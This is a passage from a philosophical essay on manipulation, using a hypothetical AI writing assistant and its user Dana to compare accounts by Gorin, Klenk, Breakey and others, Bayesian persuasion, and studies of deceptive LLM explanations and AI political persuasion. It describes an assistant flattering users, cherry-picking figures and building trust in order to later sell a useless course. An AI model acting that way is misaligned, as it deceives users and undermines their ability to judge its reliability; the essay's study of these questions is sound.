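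Trust Me has neither problem. A man plans to tell you a lie in two months' time, one so egregious that he doubts you will believe it. To win your trust, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, making true claims that you can easily check, and criticizing other people when they lie. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if you read the man's journal a year later, you could reasonably judge that he had been manipulating you the whole time. Yet his arguments were good, and you had good reason to trust him. The only reason not to trust him would have been that he was going to lie to you, and as it turned out, he wasn't.

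This man wanted your trust as well as your belief in the lie, and he got your trust. If manipulation can produce an attitude as well as an action, he had already manipulated you. That would answer the objection that he was only preparing to manipulate you, like a burglar who befriends your dog but never breaks in. This seems to be the strongest of the three cases against premise 2, because there is nothing to criticize in the arguments, in the conclusions you drew from them, or in what happened to you afterwards.

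In Gorin's example Global Warming, Candidate Green is running for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she made this central to her campaign, so she hires polling experts, adopts the most popular position on everything else whether or not she agrees with it, and argues for these positions persuasively. She wins, and then aggressively pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively even if the popular policies were the right ones and the voters therefore supported them for good reasons.

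This case is less clean, because people vote for a candidate and not for a list of arguments. If Green kept quiet about how much the climate mattered to her, her voters weighed good reasons for her popular policies but missed what they would have considered a strong reason against her. The case therefore works best as an objection to the step from premise 2 to the conclusion, since a campaign can be an illegitimate way to win votes even if every argument in it is sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, the political theorist Keith Dowding proposes ideal conditions for democratic persuasion that forbid appeals to reasons the persuader doesn't accept. Green presumably breaks that rule, but the man in Trust Me doesn't have to, since he can believe every argument he gives you.

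### Earning trust in order to spend it

Dana's assistant could do much the same as the man in Trust Me. Suppose its advice, including version A, is accurate for six months because the developer wants people to rely on it before it recommends an expensive writing course that doesn't work.

Dana's belief that her structure has improved is based on her drafts. If she found out about the plan, she could reread them and would have no reason to change her mind. Her belief that the assistant is worth relying on is based on its record, and the plan greatly affects what she can conclude from that record. She would expect six months of good advice from an honest assistant, but also from one that will be honest only until the autumn. The record is evidence that the assistant is competent, but it can't show her whether its honesty will last, and she would need to know that before letting it handle all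 her reports.

So the same reply can leave her well informed about her abilities but badly placed to judge her reliance on the assistant. If the developer drops the plan in August, that reliance may turn out well for her, as trusting the man in Trust Me did for you. On Gorin's view, she was still manipulated in the spring, and even if one rejects that word, the good outcome was a matter of luck.

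### What could replace bypassing

If Gorin is right, not all manipulation bypasses or subverts reason, and philosophers have proposed several other definitions. Only Gorin gives a verdict on Trust Me in the works described here, so the other verdicts below are what the definitions seem to imply.

Mills's definition of manipulation requires bad reasons disguised as good ones, so it doesn't cover the man in Trust Me, whose reasons are good. But Mills also describes manipulators as treating reasons as causal levers, caring whether a reason works on someone and not whether it justifies anything, and the man does exactly this. Gorin points out that these two parts of her view don't fit together. Mills observes that bad reasons are sometimes as effective as good ones, or more so, but good reasons are sometimes more effective, and someone who cares only about what works will use them when they are.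 The idea of levers is therefore the better part of her account, and it doesn't require the reasons to be bad or disguised.

According to the encyclopedia's entry, Gorin proposed in 2018 that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses or subverts anyone's rationality. Trust Me is meant to count as manipulation on this account, but it does so only if tracking covers what the man would do as well as what he has done so far. For two months his claims follow the evidence very closely, because you might stop trusting him if he made a false one. But his policy as a whole doesn't follow the evidence, since he will abandon the truth once a lie serves him better.

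In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk objects that a related account is too demanding. On that account, people manipulate whenever they don't care if the change they want is reasonable for the other person. But a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine needn't care about the ends of everyone who walks past, and doesn't seem to be manipulating them.

Klenk would rather look at how the influencer chooses a *method*. On his account, manipulation is negligent influence, in which someone picks a method because it is effective and not because it reveals reasons to the other person. He compares it to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech that shows no regard for truth, whereas a liar aims at falsehood. He gives two conditions, and an influencer manipulates by violating either of them:

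- If the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- The method, if the influencer chose it, would reveal reasons to the person.

The man in Trust Me meets the second condition, because sound arguments reveal reasons. But he fails the first, because he would happily have used card tricks if they had won your trust just as reliably. Klenk reaches the same verdict about a politician who wins an election with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it.

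Klenk's account may not do better with his own poster. Many marketers would have used a picture of a beach if beaches sold more medicine, and they fail the first condition too. This is less of a problem for Klenk because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Parents manipulate young children, and lovers manipulate each other, often without doing anything objectionable.

Klenk's conditions also need some work. He imagines influencing Mr Spock, whom you can reach only through written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so the first condition seems to imply that you could never manipulate him, which Klenk finds implausible. He adds the second condition to fix this, but proofs satisfy that one as well. Read literally, the second condition also counts a conscientious teacher as a manipulator if her explanation merely confuses the class. The largest open question is what "revealing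 reasons" means. Klenk says a method reveals reasons if it makes the person more likely to act on them because she recognizes them. He allows that feelings can do this as well as arguments, but says the idea needs clarifying.

Noggle's 2025 mistake account is harder to apply to Trust Me. On this account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be a faulty mental state or a choice against one's better judgment. You made no mistake in accepting the man's sound arguments. But you presumably thought he meant well, and one could say that this was the mistake he wanted you to make. On Noggle's earlier view, what counts is whether the influencer regards the state as faulty, and one could say that the man saw your trust as misplaced because he intended to abuse it.

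Klenk considers a similar defense of Noggle's earlier view, which is that perhaps the politician's voters violate a norm against acting on disingenuous influence. But then manipulation becomes the attempt to make people violate a norm about not being manipulated, which is nearly circular. Others object that being led into a mistake is the wrong kind of bad to explain what is wrong with manipulation, because people often experience manipulation as a violation. Noggle reports this objection in his encyclopedia entry but doesn't settle it. It has some force in Dana's case, because if she learned about the writing course, she would probably feel that the developer had used her, and not only that she had made a mistake.

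Renzo's account fits that feeling best. He holds that manipulators intentionally exploit a person's capacity to act for reasons to undermine her response to those reasons. She still exercises her agency, but for someone else's ends, and Renzo sees this as a special form of using a person as a means. If the man in Trust Me had told his lie, your own good judgment about whom to trust would have led you to believe it, so he would have turned your agency against itself. The two months before the lie are a less clear case, since you responded well to every reason you had, but he was at least trying to get you to a point where you would respond badly.

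In Global Warming, the verdict of Renzo's account depends on whether we count reasons as the voters saw them or as they objectively were. Green's voters opposed her climate policies, so from their own point of view they had reason to vote against her. If those policies were in fact right, the voters may objectively have had no such reason, in which case she did not lead them into any failure. This dependence on which reasons count is the standard objection to accounts that refer to reasons.

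Sophie Gibert argues that there is no wrong peculiar to manipulation, and that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. To apply her view to Trust Me, we would have to identify which right the man infringed before he told any lies. The encyclopedia's entry adds that we should already have grounds to believe in that right.

### When nobody clearly intends anything

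All of these cases involve a human schemer, but an assistant may not have one behind it. Suppose its developers train it to give the kinds of reply that users rate highly. It might come to give version A to people who like candour and version B to everyone else, even though nobody told it to flatter anyone. The encyclopedia's entry discusses a similar system, an algorithm that tries out variations in a platform's content, layout and notifications and keeps those that increase some target, such as purchases or votes for a candidate. It could easily end up with tactics that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately.

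Some of these accounts are difficult to apply to an AI assistant. Mills requires the manipulator to know that the reasons are bad, and Renzo's account and Noggle's early one also depend on the influencer's state of mind. To use any of them, we would first have to decide what the assistant knows or intends, which people disagree about. Noggle's newer account may be easier to apply, at least in part, because we can ask whether users end up making mistakes without first deciding what the assistant intended.

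Mills's remark about levers, on the other hand, closely fits training on approval. Developers who train only on ratings select replies by their effect on people. They favor replies that justify their conclusions only if users happen to rate those replies higher.

Gorin's definition excludes the assistant unless we drop the word "deliberately". Without it, we can ask whether the assistant's replies follow the reasons. Klenk's first condition also needs only a small change. We can ask whether training would have discouraged a given kind of reply if it had earned the same ratings without revealing any reasons. Training that aims only at approval would not have. Even version A is therefore negligent when it comes from such an assistant. That seems harsh on a careful comparison of drafts, but less so if we remember that Dana's belief about her drafts is still well supported. However, the assistant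 will be candid only as long as users reward candour, so she is in a milder version of the position she was in with the writing course.

Philosophers already had reasons to doubt that manipulation among people requires a plan to mislead. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate another person just by trying to get what they want from them while being reckless about how, and that manipulators needn't be aware they are doing this. In Kate Manne's example, Joan feels neglected by some of her relatives and showers them with expensive presents. It seems plausible that she is manipulating them into feeling guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to. Young children can also be manipulative before they are capable of complicated intentions.

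The simplest response is to drop the intention requirement, but then almost anything could manipulate us. If a week of rain makes Dana gloomy about her writing, it has influenced her self-assessment without giving her any reasons, yet nobody would say that the rain manipulated her. An assistant trained on approval differs from the rain because its past effects on people explain its behavior. It praises Dana because praise pleased earlier users. That seems to be enough to distinguish the two, and it doesn't require the assistant to have a mind.

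One could also insist that manipulation requires intention and conclude that the assistant can't manipulate anyone. Many philosophers find this unappealing, and it wouldn't help Dana. Another proposal is to look for intention or negligence in the developer. This works well for version B, since a developer who trains on approval can be expected to know that people approve of flattery. It works less well if the developer took every reasonable precaution and the assistant flatters people anyway, because Dana has then heard empty praise even though nobody was careless.

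Some philosophers therefore use "manipulation" in a looser sense, or speak of what Nyholm calls "manipulation-like" influence. This avoids arguments about machine minds, but we would still have to decide whether manipulation-like influence is as bad as manipulation itself. By the first test it would be, at least for Dana's judgment, which is all the test covers.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, gives a more principled reason for starting with Dana. He distinguishes manipulative behaviour, which the influencer engages in, from manipulated behaviour, which happens to the person influenced. Whatever is wrong with Othello's beliefs would still be wrong if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. Even if Desdemona had been unfaithful and Othello's belief were true, he could still object to how he came to hold it.

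Klenk proposes that behaviour or a mental state is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. If Othello had suspected his wife because of a bad dream, that would have been tragic, but he wouldn't have been manipulated. People can therefore be manipulated by technology that has no intentions, as long as the technology can give rise to an injustice. The drawback is that we have to know what people are owed before we can apply the account. It isn't obvious that a user has a *right* to evidence whenever she asks an assistant about her writing. Dana has a better claim if the company advertises the assistant as an honest critic.

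Intention matters even less when we look at trust over time. An assistant might earn Dana's trust with accurate advice given in good faith. A year later, the company is short of money and decides to have the assistant promote the writing course. Nobody planned this at the start, so it isn't a case of Trust Me, and it would be unfair to accuse the original developers of manipulation. But Dana's trust is just as easy to exploit as it would be if they had planned it.

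### Sound arguments that nobody asked for

Giving someone good reasons can also wrong her in ways that don't look like manipulation. Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when distrust of her agency motivates it, when it conveys that distrust, and when it intrudes on matters that are hers to decide. Suppose Dana mentions that she has decided to use the assistant for all her reports, and it responds with an excellent case for writing some of them by hand. Even if the case is correct, she could still be annoyed, because she hadn't asked and because the reply suggests that she can't have thought about it. In version A she did ask, so this complaint doesn't arise.

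Philosophers who take Tsai's point seriously disagree about what makes rational persuasion wrong when it is wrong. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts that rational persuasion isn't always respectful, but argues that the wrong is acting against the person's will. This is easier to apply to an assistant than Tsai's condition about distrust, which depends on what the assistant thinks of its user. If Dana has told the assistant not to comment on her reliance, another argument about it goes against her will, whatever led the assistant to make it.

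Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, which means roughly that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own knowledge or understanding. An assistant could do this to Dana even when she welcomes the topic, for example by telling her unasked whether she has improved when she wanted to reread her old drafts and decide for herself.

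In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (2024), Mitchell and Douglas argue that rational persuasion can be *pro tanto* wrong in more circumstances than people had recognized. An act is *pro tanto* wrong if there is a real moral reason against it, though other considerations may outweigh that reason. Mitchell and Douglas set out four conditions that are together sufficient for rational persuasion, then show that some cases meeting all four also have features that make manipulation and paternalism wrong. They think such cases are especially likely online. Mitchell adds elsewhere that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead people even if each argument is acceptable.

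A reply, *Toxic online environments are what makes rational persuasion...* (2024), blames the setting. In its example, someone reads conflicting advice about diet, can't judge which side has the stronger reasons, and may end up siding with whichever reached her first. On Mitchell and Douglas's conditions, this still counts as rational persuasion. That is worrying if rational persuasion is to be the standard for assistants, because users often can't judge how strong an assistant's arguments are.

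Defenders of the first test can accept most of this. They can say that Tsai's cases involve a different wrong, that of offering the reasons at all. Unwelcome arguments about Dana's reliance may be rude or intrusive, but if she weighs them and changes her mind, her new view is as well founded as it would have been if she had asked for them. The encyclopedia's entry makes a similar distinction. Suppose a person has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that she doesn't want arguments. Someone who keeps offering her rational ones is trying too hard to influence her but doesn't seem to be manipulating her. The test was meant to judge only how an influence changed Dana's mind, so manners and intrusion can be judged by other standards. The person reading about diets is a more serious case, because the problem there is how she came to her view.

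The same defence isn't enough for Trust Me, because the assistant's plan to sell Dana a useless course is directly relevant to one of the things she is trying to judge. She needs the drafts to judge whether her structure has improved, but to judge whether to keep relying on the assistant, she also needs to know what its good advice depends on. She can't learn that from six months of good advice.

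## What the user must be able to check

The first test requires evidence and arguments that Dana could scrutinize. It isn't enough for her to think about whatever the assistant shows her. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that influence isn't manipulative so long as it involves the person's rationality. Kamphorst and Kalis (2014), in *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation*, reply that many things affect how a person reasons, and that other people can alter them and so change which reasons she ends up endorsing. The choice of figures in version C is one of those things, and Dana can think carefully about the figures without learning what the assistant left out.

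Scrutability is the degree to which a user can check what has influenced her. It has at least five parts:

- Access to the evidence: she can look at the material behind a claim.
- A followable inference: she can see how the assistant got from the evidence to its conclusion, and could spot a gap.
- Knowledge of selection: she knows how the assistant chose this evidence and what it passed over.
- An independent check: she can test some of it without going through the assistant.
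- Time and skill: she has the hours and the ability to do all this.

In version A, Dana has the drafts in front of her, so she can read them in order and see whether her structure has improved. She knows the selection rule (every draft she wrote without help, by date) and can count the files in her own folder to check that the assistant followed it. She could also ask a colleague to compare the drafts without saying which came first. But she doesn't know why the assistant commented on structure and openings and left out, say, whether her reports get their facts right, because it gave no reason.

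Dana's skill is a bigger problem. She needs some sense of good structure to judge whether hers has improved, and that sense is part of the ability she doubts. Most people who ask about their own abilities are in this position, which is a good reason to want someone else to check.

In version C, she can verify every figure from the dates on her reports and the emails from her colleagues. She can also follow the inference and, if she stops to think, fault it, because she wrote those reports with the assistant's help and they may show little about how she writes without it. But she doesn't know how the assistant picked these figures out of six months of records. She could look for others, but she would first have to suspect that something was missing. If she checks only the figures she has, she will find them all correct and probably trust the reply more.

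### True reasons with others left out

Breakey (2023) discusses a human version of this in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*. Anna and Bob are arguing about abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice, and she knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks he would be wrong to react that way, so she doesn't mention them. Everything she does say is accurate and relevant.

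Breakey calls this rational manipulation. On his definition, the persuader aims to convince someone of a thesis she sincerely believes is true and justified. She knows of correct information that the other person might treat as important evidence against the thesis, and she deliberately leaves it out because she fears it would mislead him. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

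The definition allows ordinary advocacy. Anna may put her best points first, and if she has only five minutes, she may never reach the awkward facts. But putting those facts in the fine print to keep Bob from noticing them counts as suppression. Lack of time is also no excuse in a long or repeated conversation, so it can hardly excuse Dana's assistant, which has talked to her for six months.

The condition about expectations is harder to apply. Jurors know that the rules exclude some evidence, and customers know that a salesman won't list a car's faults. Breakey contrasts these cases with buying a car from your best friend, who sells them for a living. You might expect frankness and get a sales pitch. He thinks rational manipulation is possible when expectations conflict like this, since only a compelling reason to expect one-sidedness rules it out. Dana's assistant is a bit like the friend,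 because it talks as if it were on her side while the company that runs it gains if she keeps using it.

Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob in three ways. Bob hasn't agreed to decide on partial evidence, she doesn't trust him to weigh the facts for himself, and any choice he bases on the resulting belief is less his own. Breakey also notes that the belief is fragile. If Bob comes across the facts later, he won't know how to answer them, and he may stop trusting Anna on other subjects. The same could happen to Dana in version C if she opened the wrong spreadsheet. That risk doesn't arise in version A, because she has already seen the bad drafts.

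One objection is that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and could have looked elsewhere. Breakey answers that Bob doesn't know what information he is missing, and that persuaders usually present themselves as giving the whole case. A second objection is that true beliefs matter more than Bob's right to the evidence. Breakey allows that this could be decisive in rare emergencies, but points out that people who manage what others learn tend to overrate their own judgment.

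The second objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because a true fact can mislead. The philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists are justified in hiding some of their normal working practices from the public, since people with a naive picture of science would wrongly lose confidence in the results. Breakey rejects this because it uses people's beliefs as instruments. Suppose Dana's corrections went up in March only because a stricter manager arrived. If the assistant gives her only the March figure, she will draw the wrong conclusion. But it can also tell her about the manager and let her judge that explanation. The assistant can usually add context like this, which is better than withholding the fact.

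Version C may not meet Breakey's definition, since an assistant that produces whatever reassures people doesn't sincerely hold a thesis. But Breakey says that persuasion outside the definition can be wrong for the same reasons.

### Selection when the user reasons perfectly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that allowing for how evidence was selected protects a careful reasoner only up to a point. In the paper's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth is. He chooses which investigation to run and must by law report the full result. The judge is perfectly rational and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but the prosecutor can still get more convictions than he would from an investigation that fully revealed the truth.

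The same numbers work for Dana. At first she thinks the probability that she has improved is 0.3, and she feels reassured if it reaches 0.5. In a large group of users in her position, 30 percent would have improved. If the assistant disclosed everything, those users would feel reassured and the rest wouldn't.

Now suppose the assistant chooses its comparisons so that the result is always favourable for a user who has improved, and favourable with probability 3/7 for a user who hasn't. The probability of a favourable report is

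0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6

and by Bayes's theorem, the probability that Dana has improved, given a favourable report, is

0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

Dana feels reassured in 60 percent of cases, twice as often as under full disclosure, and half of the users who feel reassured haven't improved. Even so, she knows the assistant's policy, allows for it and arrives at the right probability.

The assistant can do this because a probability of 0.5 reassures her as much as a probability of 1. Under full disclosure, a favourable report would make her certain, so the assistant can also give favourable reports to some users who haven't improved, until such a report raises her probability only to 0.5. An unfavourable report is completely reliable, since everyone who has improved gets a favourable one. Averaged over all the reports, her probability must still equal the 0.3 she started with (0.6 × 0.5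 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3), and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit Bayesian reasoning puts on the assistant.

The reports don't make her right more often. If she had asked nobody, she would have kept assuming she hadn't improved, which is correct in 70 percent of cases. With the reports, she is right in the 40 percent of cases where the news is bad and in half of the 60 percent where it is good, again 70 percent in total.

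It isn't obvious how to apply the first test here. The assistant gave Dana real evidence, she weighed it, and her confidence of 0.5 is what the evidence supports. On that basis, the influence engages her reason. But she could complain that she asked a question the assistant could have answered and got the amount of information that suited the assistant. She can partly protect herself by being harder to reassure. If she required a probability of 0.9, no policy could reassure her in more than a third of cases (0.3 / 0.9), and only a tenth of those reassurances would be wrong.

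### If she thinks she has seen everything

Suppose the example is the same except that Dana wrongly believes the assistant discloses everything. She now thinks that only a user who has improved could get a favourable report, so a favourable report raises her confidence that she has improved from 0.3 to 1. She is reassured as often as before, and wrong as often, but she is certain when her confidence should be 0.5. At 0.5 she might still ask a colleague to read a few drafts, but she has no reason to if she is certain.

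The assistant also no longer needs to limit its favourable reports. If it sent everyone a favourable report and Dana knew this, she would ignore the report and stay at 0.3, but if she believes the assistant discloses everything, she will feel reassured every time. In the table, her judgment is correct if she feels reassured and has improved, or if neither is true.

| The assistant's policy | What Dana believes the policy is | Feels reassured | Her probability after good news | Her judgment is correct |
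|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses everything | Full disclosure | 30% | 1 | 100% |
| Favourable if she improved; 3/7 chance if not | The actual policy | 60% | 0.5 | 70% |
| Favourable if she improved; 3/7 chance if not | Full disclosure | 60% | 1 | 70% |
| Always favourable | The actual policy | 0% | 0.3 | 70% |
| Always favourable | Full disclosure | 100% | 1 | 30% |

Knowing the policy therefore limits the assistant to 60 percent. Version C is closer to the rows where Dana believes disclosure is full, since she doesn't know there were other figures.

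In the model, the assistant can't conceal a result once it has one, but in version C it conceals some. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that allowing concealment makes no difference if the receiver can verify what the sender reports and knows which investigation the sender ran. Presumably the receiver would treat any gap in the report as bad news. Dana can verify the figures, but she doesn't know what the assistant looked at, so she can't infer anything from what it leaves out.

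The model's other strong assumption is that the sender can commit to a policy and the receiver can observe it. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention schools that adopt a coarse grading scale, and clinical trials that designers must register before enrolling anyone. An assistant's training roughly fixes how it replies, but Dana can't see the policy, and its developers may not know it in detail. She could still borrow the idea behind trial registration by asking the assistant, before it opens the files, to name the drafts and measures it will compare. It would then have less room to choose the ones that come out well.

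### Explaining the influence to the user

A quicker way to judge an influence is to ask whether it would still work if it were explained to the user. Breakey has a "sunlight test" of this sort, and he thinks rational manipulation fails it because it can't work with the other person's understanding and consent. Similarly, Anthropic treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a red flag.

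The test works well for version C. The assistant would have to say something like "I gave you the figures that look good and left out the ones that don't." Dana would ask for the missing figures and withhold her approval until she had seen them. In version A, the assistant would say that it had lined up all her unaided drafts by date, which she already knew.

The disclosure test works much less well for the 3/7 policy. The assistant could explain that policy to Dana in full, including the arithmetic, and she would still feel reassured in 60 percent of cases, because the example already assumes that she knows it. The influence survives disclosure even though the assistant chose what she learns in order to reassure her as often as possible. One could argue that this makes the policy acceptable, but Dana might reasonably object to it even though it never fooled her, as you might object to a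 school that passes nearly everyone and says so in its prospectus.

"Survive" is also ambiguous. If it only means that she still holds the belief, the empty praise in version B could pass, because people can know about an influence and still be moved by it. If it means that she would have good reason to keep the belief, the test gives better answers, but we then have to know what counts as a good reason, which the test was supposed to help us decide.

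If the assistant writes the explanation, it can also select what goes into it. "I focused on the most relevant measures" is a sort of disclosure, and might in some sense be true of version C. It is safer for developers to apply the test, because they can compare an explanation with what the assistant does across many conversations, while Dana sees only her own.

### Relying on a source

Dana can't check everything, and it would be unreasonable to require her to. Most of what anyone knows about medicine, or about countries they haven't visited, comes from other people. Breakey says that respecting someone's epistemic autonomy means expecting her to weigh testimony rather than ignore it, for instance by asking whether she has reason to trust the source. A user who defers to a source because she has good grounds to trust it is therefore using her reason. She has weighed those grounds, which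 are higher-order evidence, even if she never weighs the evidence on the question itself.

A terse yes from an assistant that is also willing to say no can be worth more than a page of figures. Suppose it says yes to everyone who has improved and to one in twenty of those who haven't. After a yes, the probability that Dana has improved is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.9.

She hasn't seen any drafts, but she is still much better placed than with the favourable report under the 3/7 policy. So an influence doesn't have to fully satisfy all five parts of scrutability, because knowing how reliable a source is can make up for not seeing its evidence.

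But that only works if Dana can find out about the one in twenty. Otherwise a "yes" is worth no more to her than the praise in version B. If she has to rely on grounds for trust instead of seeing the evidence, she or somebody she has reason to trust must be able to check those grounds.

She could give the assistant pairs of reports by other writers whose progress an experienced editor has already judged, and see how often it agrees with the editor. Outside researchers could measure how often it tells people they have improved when they haven't. Writing fluently and usually being right about commas are much weaker evidence that it judges progress well, because an assistant can do both and still be very bad at telling people unwelcome things. A long record of candid appraisals would be better evidence, although *Trust Me* showed that even this can't settle whether the candour will last.

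The grounds for trusting the editor need grounds too, and this could continue forever. In practice, a few sources that don't depend on one another are enough for Dana. It is worrying if every check runs through the assistant. If the assistant recommended the editor, summarized the research on its own accuracy and reminded her how good its past advice was, she would seem to have three reasons to trust it, but all three would come from the assistant.

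Users can also become too comfortable deferring to an assistant. Breakey notes that teachers routinely leave out true information that would confuse a child, and that pupils may accept this because they know the teacher understands things they don't yet. He cites the philosopher David Godden's condition that managing what someone learns should leave her able to understand and endorse it later. A pupil can look back at the curriculum once she has grown up, but an adult who asks an assistant every month whether her writing has improved may be no better at judging it after two years. Her deference could still be reasonable each time, but she would depend more and more on whatever justifies it.

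### Explanations and facts that persuade without being accurate

These distinctions would matter less if people could generally tell when an explanation was bad. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 589 Americans. Each participant rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on each, and could then revise the rating. Roughly half of the participants got only the verdict. The others also got an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. Some of these explanations were honest, and others were deceptive and argued for the wrong verdict. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and the deceptive explanation supported it by describing a nationwide bus tour that would stop in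 Raleigh.

Deceptive explanations moved people's ratings 0.40 points more than honest ones did on true headlines and 0.29 points more on false ones. Some of that difference may be due to limited room on the scale, since a person who already thinks a headline is true can't move far when the AI agrees with her. Comparing deceptive explanations with wrong verdicts given alone avoids this problem. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72, and adding a deceptive explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72. The explanations made the AI's errors more convincing, even though explanations are supposed to make an AI system easier to check.

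When a deceptive explanation didn't logically support the verdict, however, participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less, about as much as explanations had added to their belief. There was no significant effect on true headlines. It seems that people can notice a gap in an inference even when they can't check the facts. If so, being able to follow the inference gives them some protection, but little against a logically valid explanation with false premises.

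Participants who did better on a short test of resisting intuitive wrong answers weren't significantly less affected. In an earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), the same team also found that people who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation. They rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation may have changed their self-assessment by making them feel better informed, though the experiment wasn't designed to show this.

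The study has weaknesses. It used only 28 headlines. The researchers also filtered the explanations for quality, so assistants may be less convincing in ordinary use. GPT-3 is far behind current models, which probably write better explanations of both kinds. The preprint includes a separate set of trivia questions, and one of its sample "deceptive" explanations, that a plane's black box is painted bright orange, is true.

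*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer and much larger project. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which were instructed to argue for a particular position. The researchers then compared how much participants agreed with that position with how much a control group did after no such conversation.

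They tried eight ways of prompting the models to persuade. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Prompts to appeal to people's moral values, or to listen sympathetically as canvassers do, worked less well than the plain request. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. Adapting the argument to the individual had a small effect, about 0.43 points on average.

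Giving people factual claims isn't enough to make influence reason-engaging, because the claims may be inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. This doesn't prove that false claims made the models more persuasive, because the researchers didn't vary accuracy separately from the number of claims.

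One of the training methods resembles the approval-trained assistant from earlier. The researchers built a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, they had the first model write at least a dozen replies and used the one that scored highest. For the openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and added about one factual claim per conversation, without anyone telling the models to use more claims.

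Scrutability also includes having enough time to check. When prompted to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. The conversations in the experiments lasted nine minutes on average, which would mean about one claim every twenty seconds, too fast for anyone to look them up. A user can follow each step and still have to take nearly all of the premises on trust, and a dense reply may feel like better evidence just because it contains so many claims. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in one of the experiments still showed between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift.

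Both teams studied beliefs about public matters, and it isn't clear how far the results carry over to beliefs about oneself. Dana can check claims about her writing by rereading the six drafts in her folder in an evening, whereas hardly anyone can check a claim about national crime figures from memory. But no journalist or fact-checker will look at what an assistant tells her about her openings, so probably nobody will check it unless she does.

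## The historical non-alienation test

The first test concerns what the assistant gives Dana and how much of it she can check. John Christman's test depends on whether Dana herself would disown her approval of relying on the assistant if she reflected, without distortion, on how she came to approve of it. The same reply could pass this test with one user and fail it with another, because only the second would mind how it had changed her view.

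Christman built the test by repairing an older theory, and much of its rather odd wording makes sense only as a series of repairs.

### Identifying with a desire

The older theory comes from Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, and it starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. One addict craves a drug and wishes the craving wouldn't win. Another craves the same drug and is perfectly content for the craving to run his life. On Frankfurt's view, only the contented addict identifies with his craving, which means roughly that he wants it to be the desire he acts on. A desire is a person's own if he identifies with it. (Frankfurt was writing about free will, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, and other philosophers took over his account as a model of autonomy.)

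Dana passes this easily. Whichever reply she got, she wants to rely on the assistant and is glad to be someone who does.

"Identify" is ambiguous, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If it only means acknowledging that a desire is part of oneself, the unhappy addict identifies with his craving too, since he knows he has it. If it means approving of the desire, the requirement is too strict, because people have many authentic traits that they don't fully approve of. Dworkin eventually dropped the requirement and asked only that a person be able to ask whether she identifies with her desires. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, thinks this is too weak, because someone might be able to reflect on herself but never do it, and so keep traits that she would find unacceptable if she did.

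### Beth and her psychological twin

Another problem is that identification concerns only the present. Mele's case of the dean and the brainwashers, from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), shows why that might matter. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely long hours and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, that other things matter more to her. The dean can't persuade Beth to change, so he secretly has brainwashers give her Ann's values and remove the values that compete with them. Beth now works like Ann and enjoys it, and when she reflects on her new way of life, she approves of it as fully as Ann approves of hers.

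If only present identification matters, Beth's zeal for work is as much her own as Ann's. Most people want to deny this. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, argues that only a theory that takes account of the past can distinguish the two cases, because the women now have the same relevant beliefs, desires and abilities.

One could also deny that there is any difference to explain. Weimer thinks this is Frankfurt's own response, at least about free action and responsibility. It is less strange than it sounds, since Ann didn't choose everything that made her love philosophy either. David Shoemaker instead looks for a difference in the present, and suggests that people under mind control can't critically examine the desires implanted in them. But Weimer points out that brainwashers can leave Beth's ability to reflect undamaged and make the new values so central to her identity that she judges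 everything else by them.

Requiring a person's desires to fit together well doesn't help either. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) objects that a thorough enough manipulator could produce a coherent set of desires, or even a whole coherent life.

Nobody has replaced Dana's values, so her case is much milder than Beth's. But if the history of an attitude matters for Beth, it could matter for Dana too, and we need to know which features of that history matter.

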